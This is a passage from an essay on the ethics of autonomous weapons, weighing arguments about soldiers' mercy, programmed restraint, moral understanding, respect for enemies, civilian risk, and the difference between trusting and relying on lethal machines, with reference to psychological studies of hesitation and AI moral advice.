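Trevelyan's sergeant had the same worry. He said they should have killed the German at Anzio because the man's friends would now learn exactly where the trenches were. But Zając's reasoning leaves out soldiers who fight in an unjust war even though they shouldn't. Almost every war has such soldiers, and the world is better when they spare people who are resisting them. Zając himself accepts that mercy made sense in the First World War, which he regards as unjust on both sides, because it could lead to unofficial local truces.

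His objection is also weaker for a force of machines, because a spared man who can only shoot a drone does much less harm than one who may shoot a comrade. Commanders who wanted to show mercy could therefore do so at less risk with an army of machines than with an army of people.

### Whether the choice matters in itself

In *Programmed to Obey*, the law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) defend the freedom not to shoot, even assuming that autonomous weapons obey the law better than soldiers do. They observe that the law of war permits attacks on legitimate targets but never requires them. Armies have always used this permission selectively. They fear that autonomous weapons could constantly apply all the force the law allows against every legitimate target.

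That prediction is as much about commanders as about machines, since a commander can send fewer drones or allow them to attack fewer kinds of target. The permission in the law of war also doesn't settle what an individual soldier may do, because his own army can order him to fire. Walzer notes that the refusals seemed to go against military duty even to the men who made them. So the freedom Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect is sometimes a freedom to disobey orders.

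They also make a claim that doesn't depend on how many people soldiers spare. They argue that the outcome is fixed in advance when a machine is in control but stays open until the end when a human is, so the person under attack can hope to be spared out of compassion or "sheer whim". They connect this to human dignity, because people need to believe that their own and others' choices shape their lives.

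A thought experiment counts against this. Suppose engineers program a drone to spare one lawful target in twenty at random. Nobody could predict who would live, and the targets would have as much reason to hope as if they faced soldiers who spared one in twenty on a whim. Yet hardly anyone would think this randomness restores what Leveringhaus wants to keep. Lussu held his fire because of something he noticed about the man in front of him. The value seems to lie in that kind of response to a person, and the unpredictable outcome is only a by-product of it.

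Hope also plays little part in Walzer's cases. The Austrian officer didn't know that anyone was aiming at him, and Graves's bather presumably didn't either. Shany and Shereshevsky could reply that soldiers in general benefit from knowing that their enemies are capable of mercy. They may be right, but they offer no evidence from soldiers about how much comfort this knowledge gives.

### The freedom to exceed an order

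A soldier who can disobey orders may use that freedom to kill as well as to spare. Heller's *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) challenges arguments that rely on human compassion. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, Heller insists that the calculation must include every case in which a soldier fails to show compassion and intentionally kills a civilian. Lussu's story belongs in that calculation, along with massacres by soldiers whose orders did not require them.

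Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that Walzer avoids this objection because he doesn't base his case on emotions, which include cruelty as well as pity. But basing it on choice instead of compassion makes the objection harder to answer, because compassion at least tends to favour the victim, while the ability to choose otherwise includes the ability to murder.

A better reply is that the freedom to show mercy can be partly separated from the freedom to murder. An army can already punish soldiers who murder without punishing those who show mercy. Engineers could also build a weapon that attacks only targets within its programmed limits, while a person watching through its camera can call off any attack but cannot use the weapon to attack anything outside those limits. This arrangement keeps most of what Leveringhaus values and is less open to Heller's objection than giving an ordinary soldier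 a rifle. However, it requires a working radio link and enough time for the person to look, and armies that buy autonomous weapons hope to do without both.

### Whether programmed restraint is mercy

The remaining possibility is to build the restraint into the machine. Armies have tried to turn mercy into a rule before. Francis Lieber's code for the Union Army in the American Civil War forbade soldiers to fire on sentries except to drive them back to their lines. According to Walzer, attempts to limit killing to soldiers who are actually fighting have never been stable. Such limits favour the larger and better-equipped army, so the weaker side rejects them.

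An engineer could program a drone to spare anyone who is undressed and unarmed. That would have saved Graves's bather and perhaps Orwell's runner, but not Lussu's officer or the German at Anzio, who were in uniform. Adding smokers and people admiring the sunrise would cover those two, but not Owen's German, who was spared because he looked funny. Even a much longer list would probably miss the next case, because soldiers often hold their fire for reasons nobody would have thought to include. Enemy soldiers could also exploit a known rule. Orwell thought his man was carrying a message to an officer, and if armies spared half-dressed men as a matter of policy, messengers could go half-dressed to avoid being shot.

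Rules work better for groups that people can describe in advance. Zając's main example is child soldiers. He cites an incident that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, recounts in *Army of None* (2018). A small unit was watching a Taliban-dominated village when the Taliban used a six-year-old child as a spotter. The soldiers risked failing their mission and being attacked by a much larger force, but none of them would consider killing the child. Zając concedes that a machine without special instructions would treat the child like any other combatant. He proposes stricter rules of engagement where children may be fighting, including capture or non-lethal weapons, and notes that height alone would identify many of them. Height would not identify a tall boy of fifteen, though a soldier might not recognise him as a child either.

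Shany and Shereshevsky admit that such machines would weaken their argument, although they see few signs that states plan to build them. They add that the restraint would still be "pre-scripted", which suggests that it wouldn't really be mercy. The drone can't show mercy if it feels no pity and has no reasons of its own. In *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel considers a related case, in which a weapon refuses an unlawful command. He argues that the person who gave the command has neither obeyed the law nor broken it, but has done "some third thing". Similarly, a commander who wants a bather dead, but whose drone won't attack him, has not shown mercy.

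But a commander who chooses the restriction beforehand, for the sake of the people it will protect, does seem merciful. Grant showed mercy to a crowd on a bridge without looking any of them in the face, and an order to spare a whole category of people is not very different. Grant could decide after seeing the people concerned, though, which a programmer cannot do. Programmed restraint can therefore be a general kind of mercy, closer to an amnesty than to what Lussu did.

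For the person spared, it hardly matters whether human mercy or a line of code protected him. The Austrian officer finished his cigarette without learning that anyone had pitied him. He might even have preferred the code, because human mercy is erratic. Graves's bather died because a sergeant happened to be standing nearby. A rule that protected every bather would be fairer and would probably save more of them.

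Mercy programmed into drones would also be easier to remove, since a commander who wants to kill more of the enemy can delete it from every drone at once. The same commander could have ordered Lussu to shoot men who were smoking, but Lussu, and then the corporal, would have had to agree.

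## Whether killing without moral understanding wrongs the victim

Leveringhaus's Argument from Human Agency is outweighed if autonomous weapons save enough lives. Other philosophers have looked for an objection that would still apply if the weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers. They argue that a machine doesn't understand what it is to kill someone, and that this makes the killing wrong, or at least worse, even when the machine has correctly identified the victim as an enemy fighter. If they are right, the case against delegation doesn't depend on showing that hesitation saves lives.

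### Whether moral judgment consists of rules

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) offer two arguments in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. The first is that fighting justly takes moral judgment, which nobody can write down as a set of rules. The blog post *Should we stop killer robots* (2015) explains that an autonomous weapon would have to respond to moral reasons by itself, so its programmers would have to reproduce human moral judgment in software. They couldn't do this if software consists of rules and moral judgment can't be reduced to rules.

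Purves and colleagues note that even philosophers who like rules accept much of this. John Stuart Mill, a utilitarian, thought every rule of conduct had exceptions. As an example, Sparrow (2016) writes in *Robots and respect* that intentionally killing a human being is murder, except in self-defence, between combatants in a war, or when a state carries out a sentence after a fair trial. Each exception relies on a concept, such as legitimacy or fairness, that takes judgment to apply.

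Machine learning weakens the argument. Nobody has written down rules for telling a cat from a dog in a photograph, yet neural networks do it well because engineers train them on examples. A trained network still follows instructions step by step, but nobody had to state them as rules. The argument therefore works only if no computation could match human moral judgment. That is a much stronger premise, and philosophers' failure to agree on a code of ethics is poor evidence for it. Recent language models do fall short of human moral judgment, since their moral answers can change with the wording of a question, but this doesn't show that every machine must.

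### Killing for the right reasons

In their second argument, Purves and colleagues grant that a machine might one day make moral decisions as good as a human's. They say it would still not act for the right reasons, because it would not act for reasons at all. On one common account, acting for a reason requires a belief and a desire; on another, it requires seeing some fact as counting in favour of the act. They think a computer can't have beliefs or desires, or see facts in this way. A good soldier shoots a man because the man is attacking a village, whereas a drone fires because its input matches a pattern.

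Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who longs to kill members of a certain ethnic group. When a neighbouring state populated mostly by that group invades, he eagerly joins the army. He kills only combatants and obeys the rule of proportionality, but he kills out of hatred. Most people feel that something is wrong with what he does, and that his government should send someone else if it can. Purves and colleagues conclude that a killer's reasons matter morally, even when the killing breaks none of the rules of war.

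Part of the unease is surely about what the racist might do next, since a man who wants to commit murder may stop obeying the rules when nobody is watching. But something still seems wrong even if his commanders could guarantee that he will never break them. The obvious explanation is his contempt for the people he kills, which a machine does not have. The case therefore gives no evidence that a killing is worse when the killer has no reasons, though it is good evidence that bad reasons make it worse.

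Their other example, a sociopath, is closer to a machine. He doesn't enjoy killing, but he never sees the harm he does to people as a reason against anything. If he also follows every rule, it is hard to say what his victim could complain of. An enemy fighter seems no worse off being targeted by a careful sociopath than by a bored conscript. Purves and colleagues argue more convincingly that, although every army enlists a few sociopaths by accident, deploying large numbers of them as a matter of policy would be much worse. That seems right if the army picks them for their indifference to suffering. But an army might choose machines for their accuracy, and that choice need not reflect the same attitude to the enemy.

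*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* argues that the concern about acting for the right reasons favours autonomous weapons. Real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons, so it is better to send a weapon that cannot act for the wrong ones. The article also raises the possibility that a weapon's behaviour directly expresses its commander's reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* similarly argues against Purves and colleagues that the weapon they describe is incoherent, because it makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them. If the decisions belong to the people who built and launched the weapon, then those people acted for reasons, which can be judged good or bad.

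Purves and colleagues accept that other considerations could outweigh their objection. In a passage that Heller quotes, they say that a fall in civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000 "might very well override" it. They also discuss a landmine that could tell combatants from civilians. They think it would face an objection that an ordinary mine doesn't, because it would choose whom to kill, but they accept that it might be better overall. This result is odd, because an ordinary mine doesn't understand killing either, and the person who steps on it has at least as much to complain about.

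### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow bases his objection on how the killer treats the victim. He accepts that machines may become better than people at telling military targets from civilian ones in some settings, such as underwater or in air combat, so he needs an argument that applies even there. He takes it from *War and Massacre* (1972), in which Thomas Nagel tried to explain why some acts are wrong even in a just war. Nagel held that whatever we intentionally do to a person must be "aimed at him as a subject", expressing an attitude to him and not merely to the situation he is part of.

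This doesn't rule out killing, because a soldier who shoots an enemy can still acknowledge him as a person. She has considered whether she may attack him, and so has allowed that he might have had a right to be spared. Sparrow says that relationship is missing when an autonomous weapon launches an attack. In a sense, nobody decides whether the person attacked should live or die, which seems profoundly disrespectful.

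Sparrow then raises a serious difficulty for his own argument, which treats the robot as the killer. A robot that isn't a moral agent may be only a tool, in which case the relationship that matters is between the officer who launches it and the people she means to kill. She doesn't know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a building 1,000 kilometres away. If the missile officer can respect her victims, it is unclear why the officer who launches the robot can't. Two of the three philosophers who devised the argument about right reasons later expressed the same doubt. Heller reports that Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, questioned whether a weapon could sever this relationship unless it was a full moral agent.

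Sparrow argues that the choice of weapon can itself be disrespectful. Mutilating a corpse causes no pain, yet it is a war crime because it expresses contempt for the dead person's humanity. The duty to respect the dead doesn't depend on custom, though custom partly determines what counts as mutilation. He thinks sending a robot to kill people expresses a similar contempt, because it treats them "like vermin". As evidence, he cites an opinion survey that found strong hostility to the idea. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "(much) weaker" than critics might like, but still thinks it strong enough to support a treaty banning the weapons.

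But custom can change. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, had already answered an earlier version of this argument by predicting that people would get used to robots, as shoppers got used to self-checkout terminals. Artillery gunners kill many people they never see, and hardly anyone now regards this as an insult to the victims. Nagel himself accepted that convention helps determine what counts as disrespect.

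The prediction may be correct, but getting used to something doesn't make it respectful. Crowds once attended public executions for entertainment. People may come to accept killer robots because they realise the robots were never degrading, or because they have stopped caring about the people the robots kill. Sparrow's argument has a similar problem, since the hostility in his survey may have come from fear of malfunctions as much as from a sense of disrespect. His argument is strongest as a claim about the present. If most people now regard a way of killing as degrading, an army that knows this and uses it anyway insults its enemies, much as it would by making a rude gesture.

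Sparrow still opposed the weapons in 2026. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here*, an interview published that September, he warns that machines will make more and more decisions about targets "unless people band together to stop it". But he doubts that the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object it would hit. He compares it with older weapons such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then crashes into it. He finds it hard to worry much about an anti-tank mine that can tell a tank from a tractor, and easier to see something wrong with a system like Anthropic's Claude choosing whom to attack. So his concern grows with how much the machine chooses. This fits the idea that a sophisticated weapon comes between the killer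 and the victim better than the comparison with vermin, since people kill vermin with very simple traps.

### The risk that civilians may have to bear

Simpson and Müller argue that the weapons can be permissible, without assuming that saving more lives always justifies a policy. They start with how engineers think about a bridge's "tolerance level", which is how reliable the bridge has to be given its cost, its value and who is in danger if it fails. If the bridge collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood was better spent elsewhere.

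An autonomous weapon would have to meet a required level of reliability in sparing civilians. Engineers would be to blame if they built it below that level, commanders if they used it outside its limits, and governments if they failed to regulate it. But unless the required level is perfection, the weapon will kill some civilians without anyone being to blame.

The civilians at risk never agreed to the danger, so it isn't obvious that anything short of perfection is acceptable. Simpson and Müller approach the problem through an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces some risk of death and a government can choose how to reduce it. They add policies G and H to Lenman's example.

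| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| H | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it makes a million people five times as likely to die as they would be if the government did nothing. Lenman objects that precautions should aim at the safety of each person affected, so one may not endanger some people to protect others. An opponent of autonomous weapons could say that these weapons work like F because they move danger from one side's soldiers to the other side's civilians.

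Simpson and Müller reply that the weapons could work like policy G. The soldiers who stay at home face no risk, and the enemy's civilians face less than they would from human troops. Policy H would be fairer, but it isn't available, because nobody can share out the safety of soldiers who have left the battlefield. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the weapons endanger civilians less than an all-human force would, and as little as technology allows. They expect some weapons to meet both conditions, especially where civilians are rare or easy to recognise, and they favour regulating the weapons over banning them.

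The second condition is valuable because it answers one of Sparrow's objections. He points out that an army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by saying that other armies kill three. Simpson and Müller can agree, since they don't think it's enough for machines to be better than human soldiers.

The first condition is too weak if it refers only to civilians as a group. Suppose human troops would expose each of 10,000 villagers to a 1 in 1,000 risk of death, so about 10 would die. With machines, 9,000 villagers would face a risk of 1 in 3,000, but the 1,000 who carry long tools, which the software tends to mistake for rifles, would face a risk of 1 in 500. Only about five villagers would die, but the risk to those carrying tools would double, as in policy F. Under Lenman's principle, which Simpson and Müller accept, the army would have to check that the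 weapon made each recognisable group safer, which it couldn't do from an overall casualty rate.

The comparison with human troops also raises the question of who is responsible for the danger. Simpson and Müller liken the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from natural floods but might itself collapse. The council that builds the dam doesn't cause the floods, but an invading army creates the danger from both its soldiers and its machines. Sparrow makes this point when discussing reports that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to ground operations by the Pakistani army. He says they may have been sensible to prefer drones, but agreement under the threat of something worse hardly justifies either. This is a strong objection to calling the lower risk a benefit when the war is unjust. If the war is just and will go ahead anyway, the civilians do have a claim on the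 army to use the less dangerous weapon.

Even then, Simpson and Müller's argument covers only civilians. They hold that combatants have no grounds to complain about being targeted, so they cannot use their two conditions to answer Sparrow, who thinks the weapons also wrong enemy soldiers.

### Whether the critics idealise soldiers

Opponents often describe this wrong in terms of dignity. Heyns, the former UN investigator, argued that a machine treats a person as an object. Heller quotes the critics Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer, who say it reduces the victim to "a data point".

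Heller replies that much of modern war already does this. Bomber crews know no more about their victims, and many drone strikes have targeted unidentified men because their behaviour matched a pattern. Since the early 1960s, helicopters have been able to drop the Mark 46 torpedo, which seeks out any submarine within range. Infantry fire into places where the enemy might be to see whether anyone fires back. In each case, a person decides what kind of thing to attack without choosing the individual victim. Heller says the same is true of autonomous weapons, which in his view make no decisions of their own.

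He adds that someone about to die from a distant missile can't tell whether a person or a program aimed it. Some people might even prefer the program, because a human killer could have taken pity on them and didn't. This is a good answer to the claim that victims suffer more when a machine kills them, but it doesn't answer Sparrow's claim, because one can treat people with contempt without their knowing it.

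More broadly, Heller complains that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his anger. Real soldiers are prone to overconfidence and stereotyping, and they tend to see what they expect. He says most people in a firefight simply want to survive and have little time to think about what it means to take a life. He concludes that autonomous weapons will eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. If so, forbidding them on principle would mean accepting more civilian deaths.

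Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that critics don't have to idealise anyone, because their argument requires only that human beings can understand what a violent death is and that machines cannot. They are right. A soldier may be frightened, biased and cruel, and still know that he is killing someone. Heller's evidence of human error matters a great deal when comparing casualties, but it doesn't refute an argument about moral understanding.

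They are less convincing about older weapons. They say the Mark 46 is a poor comparison because newer systems have more autonomy and use much broader criteria to identify targets. That makes the newer systems harder to predict, but it doesn't explain why a submarine's crew suffers no indignity when killed by a torpedo that understands nothing. They also say that a soldier who fires into a suspected enemy position still understands what it means to kill, however routine the work becomes. This is hard to reconcile with their earlier history of systematic killing, which argued that routine stops people from asking moral questions. To be consistent, critics would have to accept that some older weapons are also degrading, as Sparrow partly does when he notes that people are uneasy about mines and long-range killing.

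The reply is most effective against Heller's optimism about technology. Heller argues that machines can recognise objects as well as people can, citing a Chinese company's system that sorts photographs of consumer goods with 94.78% accuracy. His claim that they can spot weapons relies on a figure of nearly 95%, which, as Schwarz and Renic point out, comes from a promotional video for a product meant for places such as shopping malls. Neither figure is much evidence of how machines would perform on a battlefield, least of all in a town where combatants are rare. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will do better than people "an article of faith", which is a fair description on this evidence.

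This doesn't answer Heller's claim about what would follow if machines improved. Schwarz and Renic say some limits of machine learning may be permanent, but they can't know that. Someone who thinks the weapons are wrong in themselves has to say whether the weapons would still be wrong if they killed far fewer civilians. Purves and colleagues answer that the objection would remain but might be outweighed, which seems the most reasonable position.

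The two sides are closer on the concern that autonomous weapons could lead to more violence. Heller thinks the most persuasive objection to these weapons is that they will make it easier for democracies to go to war, because fewer of their soldiers will die. Lower civilian casualties, he adds, would make it easier still. Schwarz, in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), likewise urges people to ask whether current practice is leading to a more violent future, instead of how to make weapons comply with the law. That concern would apply equally to a machine with perfect moral understanding.

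### An argument from Jewish ethics

Shlomo Brody, who has written a book on Jewish military ethics, begins an essay in the journal Sapir with a decision from September 2003. Israeli intelligence had learned that the leaders of Hamas were meeting in a three-storey apartment building in Gaza. A bomb large enough to destroy the building would probably have killed dozens of civilians. Avi Dichter, the head of the Shin Bet security service, thought the attack was proportionate. Moshe Yaalon, the army's chief of staff, opposed it, saying that he had to be able to look at himself in the mirror afterwards. Prime Minister Ariel Sharon called off the large bomb and approved a smaller missile aimed at the third floor. The meeting was on the first floor, and the Hamas leaders escaped.

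Both men drew on the Holocaust, which had killed most of their parents' families. Dichter would not let anyone kill a Jew for being a Jew. Yaalon's mother had taught him that Jews must not be killed, but also that they must not kill others.

Brody finds nine values in the Bible, the Talmud and later Jewish writing that bear on such a choice. Every human being, friend or enemy, is made in the image of God. Shedding blood unlawfully is a grave wrong, and people should answer for their own deeds. The prophets hoped for a world without war, yet the Bible also calls on people to fight for justice. War is a collective undertaking, and leaders owe special protection to their own nation. Courage is a virtue, and how God's people fight affects his honour and theirs. None of these values always outweighs the others, so they must be weighed in each case, and no algorithm can be relied on to find the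 right answer every time.

Brody argues that people must also be able to explain, before and after they act, why they put one value ahead of another, and to learn from it. He calls this a moral accounting. He says a machine is amoral because it can't give one, even if its decisions are as defensible as ours. Genesis describes knowing good and evil as part of being human, and Brody thinks people who leave such decisions to machines give up part of their humanity. He would still let AI identify targets, estimate civilian casualties and disable air defences.

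Brody's claim that no algorithm can weigh the values faces the same difficulty as the first argument of Purves and colleagues. The idea of moral accounting avoids this difficulty because it concerns what people owe one another after a killing. It also treats the loss as falling mainly on those who kill, whereas Sparrow argues that the person who dies is wronged. Brody accepts driverless cars because a driver in a sudden emergency has no time to deliberate. By that reasoning, he should also object less to autonomous weapons in fights where soldiers have only a fraction of a second to react.

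### What doubt adds

An agent can have moral understanding without doubt, or the reverse. Suppose a soldier sees a man about to throw a grenade into a crowded bus. She shoots him, certain that she must and fully aware that she is ending his life. She acts for the right reason and treats him as a person, so neither Purves and colleagues nor Sparrow could fault her. A drone that rechecks its target and holds its fire when its confidence falls has doubt in the functional sense, but it would still fail their tests. A sociopath who checks every target carefully because the rules require it would fail them too.

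Doubt about whether one may kill at all is better evidence of moral understanding, because a person can't seriously ask that question without grasping that something is at stake. Sparrow makes a related point against having a weapon consult a human whenever it is unsure about the ethics of an attack. He says that recognising a difficult ethical question takes the same ability as answering it. This is too strong, because a new nurse can tell that a decision is beyond her, and engineers could program a weapon to consult someone whenever a child is in view. But such a rule has the same gaps as programmed mercy, and Sparrow seems to be right about cases that nobody foresaw.

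Even moral doubt isn't necessary for what these writers value. Dichter and Yaalon reached opposite conclusions, and each could defend his conclusion in moral terms whether or not he ever doubted it. Brody's list of values treats worrying about killing someone wrongly as a virtue, but fearfulness in battle as a vice.

Purves and colleagues come closest to explaining the appeal of doubt when they compare their sociopath with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A captain is about to shoot twenty villagers, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought that Jim should probably do it, but objected that utilitarianism makes the answer seem obvious. Jim could become certain that he should shoot and still find it terrible to do so. He would have lost his doubt but kept his reluctance, and the reluctance shows that he understands what he is doing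 to the man. People who object that a machine never doubts may mean that no killing could trouble it, which is also true of a torpedo or a mine.

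## What it means to trust a machine with lethal force

People who object that killing could never trouble a machine may also mean that they couldn't trust it. A soldier who finds killing terrible seems safer to be around than one who doesn't, and someone who hesitates seems to take the matter seriously. This objection counts against letting machines decide to kill only if delegating that decision requires trust and hesitation does make people seem trustworthy.

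### Trust and reliance

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), distinguished trusting people from relying on them. We rely on people when we count on what they will do, even if they do it out of habit, fear or greed, but we trust them when we count on their good will towards us. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them. After someone has poisoned food in a shop, customers who no longer trust their fellow shoppers may still buy there because they expect the new guards to deter poisoners.

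For Baier, trusting someone means accepting that they could harm you while not expecting them to. She treats most trust as a kind of entrusting, in which one person leaves another in charge of something valuable, with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has exceeded that discretion, even if he meant well.

Letting a weapon decide whom to strike resembles entrusting the decision to a person, because the weapon has discretion within limits that people have set. But in Baier's terms, people can only rely on a weapon, not trust it, because it has no good will to count on and cannot betray them. They can still trust and betray one another. If a drone kills a farmer, his family may feel betrayed by the commander who promised to spare civilians, and the commander may feel betrayed by a company that overstated the drone's accuracy.

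In one of her examples, from war, we trust even our enemies not to fire when we lay down our arms and raise a white flag. A soldier who surrenders to a drone can only rely on it to recognise the flag. This is less of a loss than it seems, because enemy soldiers may accept a surrender out of fear of punishment, and counting on that fear is also reliance rather than trust. If drones recognised 99% of white flags and soldiers respected 90%, he would have good reason to prefer the drone. Good will matters more when he has no flag and must hope that someone will try to understand his gestures.

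### Which of the two delegation requires

The political scientist Heather Roff and the philosopher David Danks apply a related distinction to autonomous weapons. In *Trust but Verify* (2018), they argue that one kind of trust depends only on whether something is predictable and reliable, so it suits any artefact. A deeper, interpersonal kind depends on understanding the other's values, beliefs and dispositions. In the slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call these "thin" and "thick" trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do in familiar conditions, while thick trust means knowing why, which helps one predict what it will do in unfamiliar ones.

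Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle or a truck, but they need thick trust in one another because a battle changes quickly and no training can cover every situation. Roff and Danks think that the autonomous weapons of the near future, which will adapt to changing conditions and make their own plans, fit neither case. Such a weapon may do something new even in familiar conditions, so thin trust is hard to achieve. It also lacks human beliefs and desires, so soldiers' usual way of working out why someone acts may not apply. They conclude that, paradoxically, more autonomy leads to less trust.

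They suggest three remedies, which armies could combine. A specialist could handle the weapon, much as a handler works with a military dog. The whole unit could train with it, in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. Armies could also change how they develop and buy such weapons, so that everyone involved understands what the weapons do and what they are for.

The comparison with dogs suggests that thick trust is weaker than trust in Baier's sense. It is a better-informed kind of reliance, and it doesn't require good will. A handler can learn what alarms a dog without supposing that the dog cares about the laws of war. A soldier can also understand an enemy sniper's values perfectly and, for that reason, expect no mercy from him.

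The paradox also holds only for some kinds of autonomy. In the Increment interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, Danks gives the example of ordering a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move through the room or whom it will consider hostile. Only the second unknown should worry a commander much. Danks says that what matters is predictability relative to what one intended. A drone that takes an unexpected route to get a better view of its target moves less predictably but may be more predictable in whom it kills. A landmine behaves very predictably but kills whoever steps on it.

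Delegation therefore requires justified reliance on the weapon's ability to tell whom it may attack, which is a demanding standard. To be 95% confident that a weapon attacks the wrong person less than once in 1,000 encounters, an army would need about 3,000 realistic tests without a mistake, because a weapon with an error rate of one in 1,000 would still have a 5% chance of passing that many (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The result would apply only to conditions like those of the tests. Danks says that engineers are good at building systems that are reliable in a particular context, but less good at building ones that notice when the context has changed.

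He therefore wants a human to decide before each mission whether the weapon suits the situation, since it may be impossible to recall it afterwards. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* similarly argues that unreliability should limit how, when and where armies use such weapons, but that it doesn't justify a blanket conclusion about all of them. This seems right as far as reliance goes.

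Defence experts often use the word "trust" for what Baier would call reliance. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines it as having expectations of an AI's behaviour without supposing that the AI has intentions or morals. The definition is harmless as long as people remember not to suppose this. But soldiers who are told to trust a machine may give it the same benefit of the doubt they give a comrade. A comrade probably has a reason for doing something odd, whereas a machine may simply be wrong. Diplomats seem to have avoided this problem, since regulatory discussions, according to McFarland's *Reconciling Trust and Control*, are about human control and hardly mention trust.

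Trust between people still matters, because most soldiers cannot test a weapon themselves. They have to rely on engineers to report its failures honestly and on commanders not to send it where it performs badly. Civilians in the area rely on the same people and are even less able to check. Engineers and commanders would still have these duties even if the machine could doubt.

### Whether people trust those who hesitate

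Hesitation might be a sign of good character, which would make it reasonable to prefer leaving decisions about killing to someone who hesitates. In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) tested how the speed of a decision affects what people think of the person making it. In their first experiment, 119 people read about Justin and Nate, who had each found a wallet full of cash in a car park. Justin decided quickly what to do, while Nate deliberated for a long time. Participants thought Justin had the better character when both men handed the wallet in, but the worse character when both kept the money.

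The second experiment, with 553 students, presented a more disturbing choice. Pamela, a struggling mother, has a wealthy employer who is obsessed with her son and offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. She takes either three seconds or three days to answer. Participants condemned her more for accepting at once than for accepting after three days. They also thought slightly better of her for refusing at once, though this difference could have been due to chance.

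Critcher and colleagues explain the results by comparing a decision to a tug-of-war between good and bad motives. A quick decision suggests that one side was much stronger, while a slow one suggests they were nearly equal. Statistical tests supported this explanation. Participants inferred certainty from speed and motives from certainty, and judged character accordingly.

An earlier, well-known experiment found that people condemn a hospital director more the longer he thinks about whether to pay for a child's transplant, whatever he decides. Critcher and colleagues repeated the part in which he lets the child die and found the opposite. On a nine-point scale of how much he deserved punishment, participants gave him 4.2 if he decided quickly and 3.4 if he decided slowly.

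Hesitation improves a person's reputation mainly when he goes on to do the wrong thing. A guard who immediately refuses an order to shoot a prisoner will probably seem better than one who refuses after thinking it over. By this standard, a machine that instantly and invariably refused to fire on prisoners would be at no disadvantage for not hesitating.

These experiments concern decision time, which people may read as a sign of doubt. In *How Decision-Making Processes Shape Both Our Choices and Our Reputations*, Spälti (2020) compared decision time with direct statements of doubt. The 871 British participants read four stories in which someone chose between money and something sacred, such as a child's life. Some learned whether the person decided quickly or slowly. Others learned whether the person had doubts, found the decision difficult or put effort into it, and a control group learned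 only what the person chose.

Spälti expected a plain statement of doubt to affect people's judgments more than decision time, which is ambiguous. The kind of information participants received made no detectable difference to their judgments of warmth and morality, but doubt affected judgments of competence somewhat more than time did. Across all four kinds of information, signs of inner conflict lowered the morality ratings of people who made the moral choice by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, and raised the ratings of those who chose the money by about 0.4. The choice itself affected their reputation far more than doubt did, making a difference of almost 2.9 points.

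In all these stories the right choice is fairly obvious, but a soldier's choice often isn't. Critcher and colleagues say that their theory makes no prediction about true moral dilemmas, or about people who are forced to decide quickly. In another study, Spälti looked at choices between two sacred values, such as which of two sick children to save, and found that decision time had almost no effect on judgments of character. In *The effects of observed decision time on expectations of extremity and cooperation*, Evans and van de Calseyde studied how observers judged people deciding how much to contribute to a common fund. The observers thought fast deciders were less moral than slow ones.

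The best evidence that people trust those who hesitate comes from dilemmas about killing. People tend to distrust someone who would kill one person to save several, but a 2016 experiment by Everett and colleagues found that they distrusted him less if he said the judgment had been very difficult. This fits the case of Jim, who may be right to shoot one villager to save nineteen but ought to find it terrible. But the evidence concerns how killers appear to others. Anyone can say a decision was difficult, and engineers could easily program a drone to pause and report that it had doubts.

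### Advisers who weigh lives

A weapon that compares the expected harm of attacking with the harm of holding fire makes a kind of calculation that people dislike even when humans make it. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 participants on how people respond to moral advice from humans and from AI. In the first, 1,008 people in Britain read dilemmas in which killing one person would save several. In some, the death was the means of saving the others, as when people hiding from soldiers smother a crying baby. In others, it was a side effect, as when someone diverts poisonous gas from a room with several patients into a room with one.

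An adviser then recommended either killing for the greater good or refusing to kill because killing is wrong. Participants trusted the AI adviser less than the human one even when they gave the same advice. When the death was a means, participants also trusted an adviser less, whether human or AI, for recommending the killing. When the death was a side effect, they tended to agree with the killing and to trust the adviser who recommended it. But once Myers and Everett accounted for whether participants agreed with the advice, participants put more trust in the adviser who recommended refusing to kill, in both kinds of dilemma.

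After agreeing with a human adviser, participants expected to agree again in future. They were less inclined to expect this after agreeing with the AI, as if it had given good advice by chance.

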